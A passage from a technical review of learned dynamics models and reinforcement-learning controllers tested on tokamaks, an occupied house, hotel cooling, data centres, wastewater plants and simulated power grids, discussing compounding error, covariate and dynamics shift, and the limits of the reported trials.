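A controller trained without a learned model did better on EXL-50U. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained their policy in a simple physics model that treats the plasma as a rigid conductor. The policy replaced the PID controller over a ten-millisecond transition, then ran the discharge for 650 milliseconds while a separate PID loop continued to control vertical position. Its average error in radial position was 5 millimetres, compared with 16 in a discharge under PID control, and its average error in current was about the same.

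But simple physics models also have limited coverage. Guo and colleagues trained the policy for plasmas that rest against a solid limiter. It could not fully sustain plasmas in the divertor configuration, where magnetic fields guide the plasma's edge into an exhaust region. They attribute this to the rigid model, which leaves out changes in the plasma's shape.

### Compounding error and higher currents on HL-3

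Wu and colleagues built their model entirely from data, using 832 discharges of HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu. The model is a recurrent network that predicts the plasma current, six measures of shape and position, and 18 coil currents. To limit compounding error, they used *scheduled sampling*, in which the network's inputs are recorded values at first and the training procedure gradually replaces them all with the network's own predictions, here over 300 passes through the data. Scheduled sampling and three other changes, including averaging several networks, together cut the average error by at least 58.8% for every type of output.

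In a test of covariate shift, a model trained on discharges of 300 to 600 kA underpredicted the current of a 700 kA discharge by 152.6 kA, though its errors in shape and position stayed acceptably low. Adding two or four 700 kA discharges to the hundreds already in the training data cut the error in current by 90%. With six, the model came close to one trained on all 67 available.

The control experiments did not test this kind of extrapolation, because Wu and colleagues trained the policy to reproduce a 300 kA discharge already on record. The policy set the voltages of 17 coils a thousand times a second. In the first campaign, it controlled the plasma for 100 milliseconds in each of the three discharges that gave usable results. The plasma often disrupted after control returned to the PID system, which Wu and colleagues attribute to that system and to a vertical-position controller still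 under development. In the second campaign, the same policy ran for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds in three discharges without a disruption.

In the longest of these, the policy followed its shape targets closely, but the plasma's position stayed slightly off target. Wu and colleagues suggest that gas injection and heating, which the magnetic controller does not govern, partly caused this. In another discharge, they lowered the targets for triangularity (how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is) to 0.2 below their training values, and the policy reached the new targets within about 50 milliseconds. The successful runs show that a policy from a learned model can control a real plasma for short periods, but they do not give a reliable failure rate.

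### Safer shutdowns at TCV

*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) used much less data to study the ramp-down, the phase in which operators reduce the plasma's current and energy before ending a discharge. Many quantities change quickly at once during this phase, and existing simulators have to make uncertain assumptions about them. The training set contained 311 ramp-downs from TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Only five of these, all incomplete, were close to the high-performance conditions of interest.

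To compensate, they built known physics into the model. In simplified form, its equation for the plasma's stored energy $W$ is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau} + P_{\text{heating}} - P_{\text{radiated}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time over which the plasma loses its energy. A formula with learned coefficients gives $\tau$, and a neural network can correct it by at most 25% either way. Other small networks estimate part of the heating and the radiated power. The physics structure limits how far the model can go wrong where data are scarce.

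An optimiser then used the model to design a schedule for the current, shape and heating. It tested each schedule against many random versions of the starting conditions and plasma response, so a schedule that worked only under the model's best estimate would score badly. Wang and colleagues programmed the best-scoring schedule in advance, and conventional controllers carried it out.

One failure came from an uncertainty that the researchers had left out of their simulations. In discharge 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall deviated slightly from the plan. This raised the growth rate of a vertical instability tenfold, and the plasma disrupted. The researchers added random gap errors to the simulations and designed a new schedule. In a later discharge, similar gap errors had almost no effect on stability. They also retrained the model with new data between experiment days.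 Retraining the model and redesigning the schedules took less than ten hours in total.

All four discharges on the final day ended below the target current of 40 kA. Under the original schedule, the plasma had disrupted at about 80 kA. Two of the four started at 170 kA, about 20% above the usual current for this type of plasma, and the training set contained no ramp-down of that kind. One of these also lost some of its heating and developed an instability that the model did not include, but it still ended safely.

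Two differences may help explain why the TCV model succeeded while the HL-3 model made errors at 700 kA. The HL-3 model had to predict the plasma current from the coil voltages, but the TCV model was given the current's rate of change as an input, so it never had to predict the current. The safety margins in the TCV schedule could also absorb moderate errors.

The experiment consisted of nine discharges, two of which were used to fix a software fault. The energy remaining at the end was significantly lower than in five earlier high-performance discharges. The improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging discharges were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small and uncontrolled conditions, such as the state of the wall, vary between experiments.

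### Hidden conditions and noisy sensors at DIII-D

DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, has a far larger archive. For their rotation study, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained an ensemble of 25 recurrent networks on about 18,000 discharges. Each training rollout used one randomly chosen network, so the policy had to work with many plausible versions of the plasma. In simulation, the policy's tracking error was 29.5, compared with 33.0 and 84.6 for two methods that penalise uncertain predictions.

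However, they scored the policies in the same ensemble, averaging its 25 predictions, so errors shared by all the networks would have gone unnoticed. A benchmark from June 2026, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, has the same limitation because it uses a learned model of DIII-D both to generate the training data and to score the resulting policies.

The follow-up paper, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026), added a separately trained model of a different type as a second test, and the ranking of policies changed. For rotation control, a policy that also received the elapsed time beat a basic policy in the original ensemble, with a return of −316 against −383 (closer to zero is better). In the second model it did worse, at −418 against −372. A ranking from either model alone would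 have been unsafe to rely on, whichever model is closer to the real plasma.

The paper's own policy ranked first in both models. It receives a summary of the recent past, taken from the internal state of the prediction networks, because two plasmas with similar readings can evolve differently. Its advantage on rotation over the basic policy shrank from 22% in the original ensemble to 7% in the second model, where the difference was small relative to the statistical uncertainty.

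Training the policy on realistically noisy inputs had the largest measured effect. The model learned from smooth profiles that physicists reconstruct after a discharge, but the controller receives noisier estimates in real time. Sonker and colleagues trained a converter on about 5,000 discharges to turn the smooth profiles into realistic noisy ones, which they gave to the policy during training. In simulated tests with noisy inputs, the return for rotation improved from −1,032 to −405 in the original ensemble and from −1,544 to −482 in the second model. Even with an accurate plasma model, a policy can therefore perform poorly if its inputs change between training and use.

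Sonker and colleagues ran the final system in two real discharges. For rotation, the typical error was 27 kilometres per second, about 20% of the average target. For electron temperature, it was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, or 52% of the average target, and the temperature was mostly too high. The second test was difficult because the temperature was already rising steeply when the policy took over. Neither discharge was compared with one under another controller, and the paper describes both as demonstrations.

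### Correcting the model between discharges

A model trained on years of data from one machine can also become less accurate as the machine changes. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) addressed this dynamics shift at the DIII-D tokamak in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*. They wanted to prevent tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field forms "islands" that let energy escape. Their neural model was trained on data from 2010 to 2019, and maintenance, new hardware and the after-effects of earlier experiments had since made its predictions less reliable. The few minutes between discharges were too short to retrain it, and one discharge would have added too little data anyway.

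They left the neural model unchanged and used a Gaussian process to learn its errors. For a heating setting and target pressure $x$, the corrected prediction of the time until a tearing instability is

$$\mu(x) = \hat t(x) + k(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $\hat t(x)$ is the neural model's prediction, and $\Delta$ lists its errors in earlier discharges. The remaining terms give more weight to errors from discharges with settings similar to $x$. The method then chooses the heating with the highest value of $\mu(x)$ plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes tries settings it has little data on. After each discharge, it adds the new error to $\Delta$.

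In a test on 281 past discharges, the combined method found good settings more reliably than the neural model or a standard Gaussian process alone. On the real machine, it avoided the instability in four of eight discharges, whereas 77% of 61 earlier discharges with similar settings had become unstable. The average time before an instability or the end of the stable period rose from 2,424 to 3,339 milliseconds.

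Eight discharges are too few to be sure of an improvement, as Sonker and colleagues acknowledge. If each had the historical 23% chance of staying stable, four or more would stay stable about 9% of the time. The method also sets the heating before the discharge starts, so it can correct the model for the next discharge but can't react to unexpected behavior in the current one.

### A simulated change of plant

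A policy that reacts to measurements may tolerate some shift in dynamics without any correction to its model. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) tested this entirely in simulation in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*. They trained one policy in a physics simulator of an ITER-sized plasma to control the stored energy and the safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines twist and is related to stability. They then froze the policy and tested it on two altered simulated plasmas, with changes to the heat transport model, the conditions near the plasma's edge, the density and the share of beam power absorbed.

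The combined tracking error was 3.17% on the training plant and 5.30% and 4.25% on the altered ones. These figures come from different sets of targets, so their differences don't measure the effect of the shift alone, and Choi and colleagues report only one training run. Still, the policy completed every run. One likely reason is that it makes small changes to the current, heating and shape every half second, so it can keep adjusting until the measurements approach their targets, even if the plasma responds more strongly or weakly than in training.

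This only works if the measurements are right. In another test, Choi and colleagues added 50 megajoules to the stored-energy reading while the target was 270. The policy brought the reading back to about 273 megajoules, so the true energy had fallen to about 223.

The task was also easier than the one in *From Forecasting to Feedback*. Choi and colleagues' simulator applies the requested current and shape with small random deviations and does not model the lower-level controllers that would have to achieve them. The policies that Shi and colleagues tested had to do that lower-level control themselves every millisecond, and some lost control of the plasma in less than half a second.

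## What happens when learned models run heating, cooling and water treatment?

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports a trial of two controllers in an occupied house in Indiana, each run for about a month. The researchers found only four earlier tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totalling 43 days of operation. There have also been a few live trials in other residential units, a data centre and commercial cooling systems. Most of the remaining evidence comes from simulations, plant records and a hotel controller whose commands never reached the valves.

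### A month in an occupied house

The house dates from the 1920s and has a heat pump with electric backup heating, which is much less efficient. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead, replanned every hour and used models with the same simple structure.

One controller used a conventional form of MPC. Engineers fitted its model in stages, tuned its cost function by hand and then left the model unchanged. The other used model-based reinforcement learning. It learned its model and cost-function weights from records of the existing thermostat, then kept adjusting both while it ran, usually once a night.

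MPC ran in February and March 2023 and reinforcement learning in January and February 2025. After removing incomplete days, Mulayim and colleagues had 23 days for each controller and 65 days of ordinary thermostat control from the winter of 2022–23. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
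| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Estimated share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The difference between the two controllers is not statistically significant under either adjustment. The thermostat data come from the earlier winter, so the comparison also assumes that the house and its occupants' habits stayed much the same for two years.

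The occupants reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning. The first report came on the second day, when the house was cold. The cause was probably the cost function rather than the model of the house, because the learned weight on temperature had started near zero, though it rose quickly during the first day. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C. That matched the occupants' stated preference at the time, so better temperature predictions alone might not have prevented the discomfort.

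### How the house model went wrong

The model treats the house as one body of air that exchanges heat with the outdoors and with the heavy parts of the building:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_m - T}{R_m} + \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R_{\text{out}}} + Q_{\text{heat}} + A\,I_{\text{sun}}.$$

Here $T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_m$ the temperature of the heavy parts and $C$ the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The resistances $R_m$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ describe how slowly heat flows, $Q_{\text{heat}}$ is the heating, and $A$ is the effective area through which sunlight $I_{\text{sun}}$ warms the house.

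The first problem was the training data. The MPC model learned from a month in which the occupants lowered the thermostat every night, so the data showed the house cooling and warming up again. The reinforcement-learning model learned from a month of mostly constant setpoints. If the indoor temperature never changes, the left side of the equation is zero and the data contain no information about $C$. The term $(T_m - T)/R_m$ is then constant, and many pairs of $T_m$ and $R_m$ give the same value.

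The two fits gave matching values of $R_m$, but the reinforcement-learning model had a $T_m$ of 26.25 °C, compared with 20.6 °C for MPC, and its $R_{\text{out}}$ was about half as large. Mulayim and colleagues consider the fitted values similar enough to be reassuring, though there are no true values to check them against. But the differences matter in cold weather. At 20 °C inside and 8 °C outside, both sets of values imply a heat loss of about 5.3 kW before sunlight and other gains. At 0 °C outside, they imply 9.2 kW for MPC and 12.9 kW for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model had learned from November records and was used in January and February.

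Mulayim and colleagues also rejected some fits that predicted the next temperature more accurately. When they simulated an hour of full heating, those models appeared to understate its effect considerably. A likely reason is that a thermostat adds heat as the house loses it, so the temperature barely moves even when the heating power changes a lot. A model can then achieve a low error by predicting little change. This is a case of objective mismatch, because planning depends on predicting the heater's effect. Mulayim and colleagues chose the fit that best reproduced the existing thermostat's actions, although its temperature error was higher, at 0.64 °C.

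Another error arose because the heat pump did not follow the plan exactly. The controller planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in half-degree steps, so the software sent the next planned temperature, rounded to the nearest step. The thermostat also used its own sensor, while the model used one in the return air duct. As a result, the thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than planned, and the house used less energy than the controller had predicted.

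MPC had the same problem, but its model did not learn from the results. The reinforcement-learning controller compared measured temperatures with those in its plans and adjusted its model to reduce the difference. If the plan assumed 3 kW of heat but the house received 2 kW, the house would be colder than planned, and the update could wrongly change the model of the building to account for it.

During the month, the effective solar area $A$ drifted from near zero to a negative value, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between planned and actual heating and the lack of deliberate variation in the controller's actions both contributed. The trial doesn't separate their effects. A controller that keeps learning also risks learning from actions that never happened, if a network fault stops a command but the log records it as carried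 out. In this trial, faults in outside services or measurements interrupted the controller five times, for a total of about seven days.

### Why the controller still saved energy

Much of the saving comes from a colder house. Adjusting for the indoor–outdoor temperature difference reduces the estimated saving for reinforcement learning from 20.9% to 8.0%, a drop of about three-fifths. For MPC, the estimate drops by a little over a third. These shares are approximate because they come from two separate regressions.

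Some of the drop in temperature was welcome, because the ordinary thermostat kept the house slightly warmer than the 19.5 °C that the occupants preferred on average over the day. But reinforcement learning kept the house 1.2 °C below that average, and MPC kept it 0.4 °C below.

The remaining 8% reflects more efficient heating. From the records, the controller had learned a high penalty for backup heat, and on one cold day it used the backup once, while the ordinary thermostat used it three times. The controller could make that choice without an accurate estimate of the sun's effect, because it mainly had to rank a plan with backup heat below one without.

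Mulayim and colleagues credit the equation's physical structure with preventing erratic control even after the coefficient $A$ became negative. The hourly measurements corrected the starting temperature of each plan, and a separate rule blocked any setpoint below 17 °C.

An inaccurate model can still eliminate the benefit. When the team later used the same MPC method to cool the house, they reused the fitting code without tuning it, which cut the work to two days. The model was not accurate enough to match the savings from the heating trial. Engineering time matters commercially because a day of it can cost as much as a typical home saves on energy in several years.

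Policies trained in learned simulators have also run in real residential units. Mulayim and colleagues list two trials in a demonstration building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. One used a recurrent network as the simulator and saved 27% of heating energy over five days. The other used a neural network with physical constraints built in and saved 26 to 32% over 30 days without reducing comfort. The heating systems and baselines differed from those in Indiana, so the percentages don't show which method is better.

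### Predicting only what the heater can change

The Indiana model took the weather from a forecast. Some other building models predict the weather and electricity prices along with the indoor temperature. This adds errors to a rollout for no benefit, because a heat pump doesn't affect the weather or prices. The world model in *Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts only the change in indoor temperature. During a rollout, it takes the weather and prices from the records of the period it is replaying. A separate formula predicts the reward.

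Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues tested this on a house with a heat pump in BOPTEST, a standard set of detailed building simulators. They trained the controller as in Sutton's Dyna, alternating a week of control in the simulated house with 24-hour rollouts in the learned model, which provided about 20 hours of experience for every hour in the simulator. The simulator weeks ran in calendar order, as they would in an actual building.

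The world model was much less accurate for actions outside its training data. Over one-day rollouts, its average error rose from about 0.08 °C for recorded action sequences to 0.90 °C for new ones. (These figures assume the paper swapped the labels of its two error measures, because it reports a root mean squared error smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible. Both measures rose about ninefold or more.) An error of 0.9 °C is large when the comfort range is three degrees wide, but the model still captured the general response to heating.

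Policies trained with the model performed well despite these errors. After ten weeks of training, they cost 5.3% less to run in the coldest fortnight than policies trained for the same time without a model, and 17.0% less in a spring fortnight. These comparisons exclude runs with a lot of discomfort. After only five weeks, they performed better than policies trained without a model for 50 weeks, mainly because they caused less discomfort at a similar cost.

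The five- and ten-week policies had trained only on weather from before 17 January, so the spring test involved covariate shift. They performed well, but the test measured their performance, not the world model's accuracy in spring. The savings are relative to another learning method, not an ordinary thermostat, and the policies received perfect weather and price forecasts.

Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues varied rollout length from 6 to 96 hours and found no clear effect on cost or comfort after five weeks, although they trained only three policies at each length. This may be because houses lose heat, so errors in the indoor temperature tend to shrink. Replaying the real weather also prevents weather errors from building up.

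### When a simulator learns the old controller's habits

A model trained on records from a working controller can also get cause and effect wrong. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, encountered this problem in two hotels, where valves control the flow of chilled water to the cooling units. The existing controllers open a valve when a room is hot, so open valves tend to accompany hot rooms in the records, even though opening a valve cools the room.

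Their first learned simulator predicted the next change from the seven most similar moments in a unit's history. For some units, it predicted that opening the valve would raise the temperature instead of lowering it, because valves in the data tended to be open when it was hot. For most units, changing the valve did not affect the predicted temperature. On 26 of 45 units, predicted energy use moved in the opposite direction to the valve, although the two rose and fell together in the original data.

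One policy trained in this simulator for 600,000 steps without improving, because the simulated rooms did not respond to its actions. Ali and colleagues added physical rules, which corrected the direction of the energy predictions and cut the error over six hours to about a sixth. But policies still moved into conditions absent from the records, and every remedy that worked did so by keeping them closer to the recorded data. The team eventually abandoned the simulator and now trains policies directly on recorded transitions, penalising actions that differ greatly from those of the policy already installed.

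That installed policy, which came from the old simulator, has run in *shadow mode* on 104 units since September 2026. It receives live readings and recommends valve positions, but the existing controller still moves the valves. In the live data, fans were off in 23% of the readings from one type of unit, whereas the exported records had shown them as always on. The policy had not encountered those units in training, and its recommendations for them jumped between the extremes.

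Shadow mode is an open-loop test. It can reveal unfamiliar inputs and strange recommendations, but not policy-induced shift, because the policy's choices never affect the rooms. Ali and colleagues therefore claim no energy savings or improvement in comfort.

### Data-centre experiments

Deliberately varying the controls can separate the effect of an action from the old controller's usual behaviour. In 2018, Nevena Lazic and others at Google described an early example in which they used model predictive control (MPC) to regulate temperature and airflow in a large working data centre. They varied the cooling controls within safe limits for a few hours and fitted a linear model to the results. Using this model, the MPC controller cooled the server floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers.

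Google and DeepMind later applied reinforcement learning to commercial cooling systems. In 2022, Jerry Luo and others reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two facilities. Ali and colleagues describe the system as having a learned simulator and a policy that stayed fixed between periodic updates. Hard constraints limited what the policy could do to the chillers.

### Estimating energy use without the controller

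A building runs under only one controller at a time, so nobody can measure directly what another would have used that day. Ali and colleagues estimate it with a regression fitted only to days when the ordinary system was in charge. If $\hat E_d$ is the predicted energy use for day $d$ and $E_d$ the metered use, the estimated saving is

$$S_d = \hat E_d - E_d .$$

The regression predicts cooling demand mainly from how far the day's average outdoor temperature exceeds 20.25 °C. Below that point, outdoor temperature adds nothing to the prediction. Humidity also has a large effect. The regression uses no output from the controller, which makes it an independent check. The savings estimate for the Indiana house comes from a similar but simpler regression.

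Ali and colleagues tested the method on periods when the ordinary system was running, so the correct saving was zero. Over one 46-day period, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total. Daily errors were much larger but mostly cancelled out. Across the test periods, the typical daily error was 8.6 to 13.1% of average use.

Dynamics shift can also make the regression less accurate. In December 2025, the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier at comparable peak heat and humidity. Over a 43-day validation period, the predicted total was off by 7.85%, above the team's limit of 5%. An error that large could hide an efficiency saving like the 8% in the Indiana house, or show one that didn't exist. Retraining on 607 days of data reduced the error in the total for another test period from 6.05% to 1.38%.

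Even without such a change, a short trial may not measure savings precisely. Ali and colleagues calculate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, with 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months.

### Simulators for wastewater treatment

Wastewater plants remove phosphorus partly by adding metal salts, which bind to it. Too little leaves phosphorus in the water, and too much wastes money. The process is hard to model because the incoming water varies unpredictably and bacteria also remove some of the phosphorus. In *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control* (2024), Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues trained six types of model on 19 months of records from a full-scale plant at Agtrup, Denmark.

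All six models were more than 97% accurate one step ahead, but this is an easy test because the phosphorus level usually changes little in one step. Mohammadi and colleagues then ran the models in three-hour open-loop rollouts from four starting points, and none was reliable from all four. The predictions of a recurrent network and two linear models followed the process at first, then flattened towards a constant value. Three models based on the transformer, a type of neural network, reproduced more of the variation but often predicted the wrong level. All six missed sudden changes, some of which may have been sensor faults.

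The group next tried to reduce the compounding error in *Improved Long Short-Term Memory-based Wastewater Treatment Simulators for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2024). They took a trained recurrent network and continued training it on its own predictions, a form of multi-step training. They also changed the loss function to favor rollouts with the right shape, even if the timing was slightly off. They tested the model on 365 day-long rollouts of 1,440 steps each, spread over a year.

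The best version reduced the average squared error from 0.92 to 0.52, but the gain depended on the season:

| Month | Original model | Best retrained model overall |
|---|---|---|
| November | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| December | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| January | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| May | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| June | 1.94 | 0.64 |

In December, retraining made the squared error nearly six times as large. But the shape of the predictions improved even in winter, according to a measure that allows one curve to be stretched in time to match another. A controller keeping phosphorus below a limit needs predictions with the right level as well as the right shape, so the original model might be better for winter.

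*Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment with Time Delays* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2024) used a refined version of this simulator to train a dosing policy. The reward combined the cost of the chemicals, the Danish tax on discharged phosphorus and a penalty for missing the target level. Measurements arrive late and doses take time to work, so the group trained policies with no delay, a constant delay and a random delay. The policy trained with random delays did best, cutting phosphorus emissions by 36% and total costs by 9% in simulation compared with conventional control.

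These savings are predictions from the learned simulator, not measurements from the plant. As in the first DIII-D rotation study, scoring the policy in the simulator where it was trained could hide model exploitation. The plant's records have the same weakness as the hotels'. The existing controller sets the dose according to the measured phosphorus, so a model can confuse the effect of a dose with the reason for it. The three-hour tests replayed recorded doses, so they could not detect this confusion.

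In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) built a model in which past measurements set the starting state and planned actions enter only through the equations that move the state forward. They trained it on two years of records from the full-scale Avedøre plant in Denmark, where 43% of the values were missing and the time between readings varied from 1 to 20 minutes. The model switches between sets of dynamics because treatment alternates between phases with and without oxygen.

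Over 10,000 test rollouts of 1,000 steps each, the model's error was 40 to 46% lower than that of the closest existing type of model. Its predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen were more accurate throughout than a baseline that assumed no change. When some sensors were missing from the historical input, the error rose by at most 10%.

Simethy and colleagues intend the model for comparing operating plans before a shift, not for automatic control. Changing the planned oxygen level changed the ammonium level the model predicted. However, the plant never ran those alternative plans, so this result doesn't show that the predicted changes are correct.

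Other water projects have avoided relying entirely on a simulator. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) describes a policy that trains on models of pump flow and tank level learned from plant records. The policy then continues learning on the physical station to correct mismatches between the models and the station. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) studies a drinking-water plant for which the researchers had no detailed simulator and could not afford to commission one. They learned predictions directly from the plant's live data, as a step towards control. Even prediction was difficult, because the readings were noisy and incomplete and the plant switched between producing water and cleaning its filters.

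## How do learned models of power grids fail when the grid changes?

A power grid changes whenever demand rises, a generator stops or a line goes out of service. Many learned grid models are very accurate before such a change but lose most of that accuracy after it. The tests described here all use simulated grids, and the evidence about real outages comes from news accounts.

### Power flow, optimal power flow and the N-1 rule

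Engineers describe a grid as a set of *buses*, the points where generators, loads and lines meet. A *power flow* calculation takes the demand and generation at the buses and finds the voltage at every bus and the power on every line. In an alternating-current (AC) grid, each voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which describes the timing of its wave relative to a reference. The equations are nonlinear, so a solver has to find the answer by repeated approximation. A common linear approximation, confusingly called DC power flow, fixes the magnitudes and gives the flow between buses $i$ and $j$ as

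$$P_{ij} = B_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where $\theta$ is the voltage angle and $B_{ij}$ measures how readily the line carries power.

Suppose a town uses 100 MW and two parallel lines connect it to a distant power station. The voltage angle difference is the same across both lines, so the power divides in proportion to their susceptances $B$. If the ratio is 3 to 2, the lines carry 60 and 40 MW. If the first line fails, the second carries all 100 MW, although demand and generation haven't changed.

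*Optimal power flow* (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand and stay within the limits of lines, generators and voltages. Grid operators also follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. Suppose each line can carry 80 MW, the distant station charges €20 per megawatt-hour and a small plant in the town charges €50. The two lines could deliver all 100 MW for €2,000 an hour, but losing either would overload the other. Under the N-1 rule, the operator takes 80 MW from the station and 20 MW from the local plant, for €2,600 an hour.

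An operator may need to solve thousands of such problems for different demands and outages. Learned surrogates promise to do this much faster.

### Static and dynamic models

A *static surrogate* maps demands to a grid state or a set of generator outputs in one step. It can replace the power-flow solver inside a world model, but it isn't a world model by itself because it doesn't predict the next state from the current one. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) points out that each operating point comes from an algebraic calculation, while running a grid takes a sequence of decisions.

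A static surrogate computes each answer from new demand figures, not from its previous answer, so its errors don't compound over time. It fails when conditions differ from its training data, or when its answer violates a physical or operating limit.

A *dynamic model* predicts how voltages, frequencies and generator speeds change in the seconds after a disturbance. Each predicted state depends on the one before, so errors can compound.

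### Heavy load on the 118-bus grid

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about a dozen learned methods for optimal power flow. Its distribution-shift tests used a standard grid with 118 buses, 54 generators and 186 lines. The training data contained 10,000 solved cases in which demand varied randomly around its normal level, with a standard deviation of 12%.

Raising that standard deviation to 25%, with the same operating limits, made the results moderately worse. The median increase across methods and measures was about threefold for DC problems and twofold for AC problems.

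Results were far worse in the *active-power-increase* scenario, which represents a heavily loaded, congested grid. The prediction error of a plain neural network, defined as the average error in generator output divided by the average output, rose from 0.711% to 78.020% for the DC problem and from 0.306% to 87.063% for the AC problem. When Liu, He and colleagues fed the outputs of a graph neural network into an AC power-flow solver, the solver failed to converge in every case.

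This scenario changes the operating limits as well as the demands, but the plain network receives only the demands. The jump therefore reflects both covariate shift and a change in the true rule linking demand to the best dispatch, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects.

The town example shows why congestion is hard to learn from ordinary data. The cheapest dispatch uses only the distant station until demand reaches 80 MW, after which every additional megawatt comes from the local plant. If the training data only includes demands below 80 MW, the local plant is always off, so a network trained on such data would probably still assign everything to the station at 120 MW. That dispatch would cost €2,400 an hour, a third less than the correct €3,600, but only because it breaks the limit. Most methods in the benchmark also produced dispatches that looked much cheaper than the optimum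 but violated the constraints.

### Physics in training and physics in use

Five of the tested methods included physical constraints in their training losses. A typical loss of this kind is

$$\lVert \hat p - p^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{violation}(\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted dispatch, $p^*$ the correct one and $\lambda$ the weight given to broken limits. The training procedure calculates the penalty only for the training demands and the training limits. The penalty influences the network's coefficients, but nothing checks the answers once training ends. Under the active-power-increase scenario, the violations of these five methods were of the same magnitude as those of the plain network.

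*Projection* applies the constraints when the model is in use. It replaces the prediction $\hat p$ with the closest dispatch that satisfies the current limits:

$$\min_p \lVert p - \hat p \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to today's power balance, generator limits and line limits.}$$

If a neural network assigns 120 MW to the distant station and nothing to the local plant, projection replaces this badly wrong prediction with the closest permitted dispatch, which is 80 MW from the station and 40 MW from the plant. In this example that is also the cheapest dispatch, but projection doesn't guarantee this. In the benchmark, projection kept violations low for the DC problem because it used the new scenario's limits and grid data.

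For the AC problem, a method that reran a conventional optimiser whenever the network's answer failed a check also kept violations low. But every answer failed the check, even on familiar data, so the optimiser had to run every time. On the 118-bus grid, the method took 564 milliseconds per case, compared with 11 for the network alone. On a 300-bus grid, the optimiser failed in 10.8% of cases. Liu, He and colleagues therefore caution that this robustness can't be credited entirely to the learned predictor. Both methods also depend on correct information about the grid. If the operator's records still list a disconnected line as connected, projection will enforce the wrong limits.

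Even without a distribution shift, low prediction error and near-optimal cost don't reliably indicate that a dispatch is feasible. On the 300-bus DC problem, linear regression produced dispatches whose total cost was within 0.003% of the optimum on average, yet they violated network limits. Moving output between two generators with similar prices barely changes the total cost but can overload a line. More training data didn't fully solve the problem. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 35,000 cases, violations of the limits on reactive power, which helps support voltage, fell more slowly than prediction error.

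### Operator shift

*Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez et al., 2024) reported that learned grid models lost significant accuracy after a single line was disconnected. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) calls the cause *operator shift*. An outage changes the mathematical operator that maps demand and generation to voltages and flows, so the same inputs have different correct outputs.

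An obvious remedy is to give the model the new *topology*, meaning the list of which buses are connected. PowerFlowNet, a graph neural network that passes information along the lines, receives exactly that. Jolotia and Pareek compared it with other methods on a 30-bus grid after removing the most heavily loaded line and then the two most heavily loaded lines. The table gives average errors in voltage magnitude, as a percentage of nominal voltage:

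| Method | Intact grid | One line out | Two lines out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-GP, no data from the new topology | 0.011 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| PowerFlowNet, given the new topology | 0.006 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| TTF-Ensemble, retrained on 400 solved cases | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| In-Context Whitening, 400 solved cases | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Giving PowerFlowNet only the new topology did not help it much because its training data contained a single topology. In the town, the first line's share of the power is $B_1/(B_1+B_2)$. A network trained only on $B_1 = 3$ and $B_2 = 2$ can learn that the share is 60%, but its data don't show how the share depends on $B_2$. Like the new block shapes in PushT, a new topology counts as covariate shift if the model receives it as an input.

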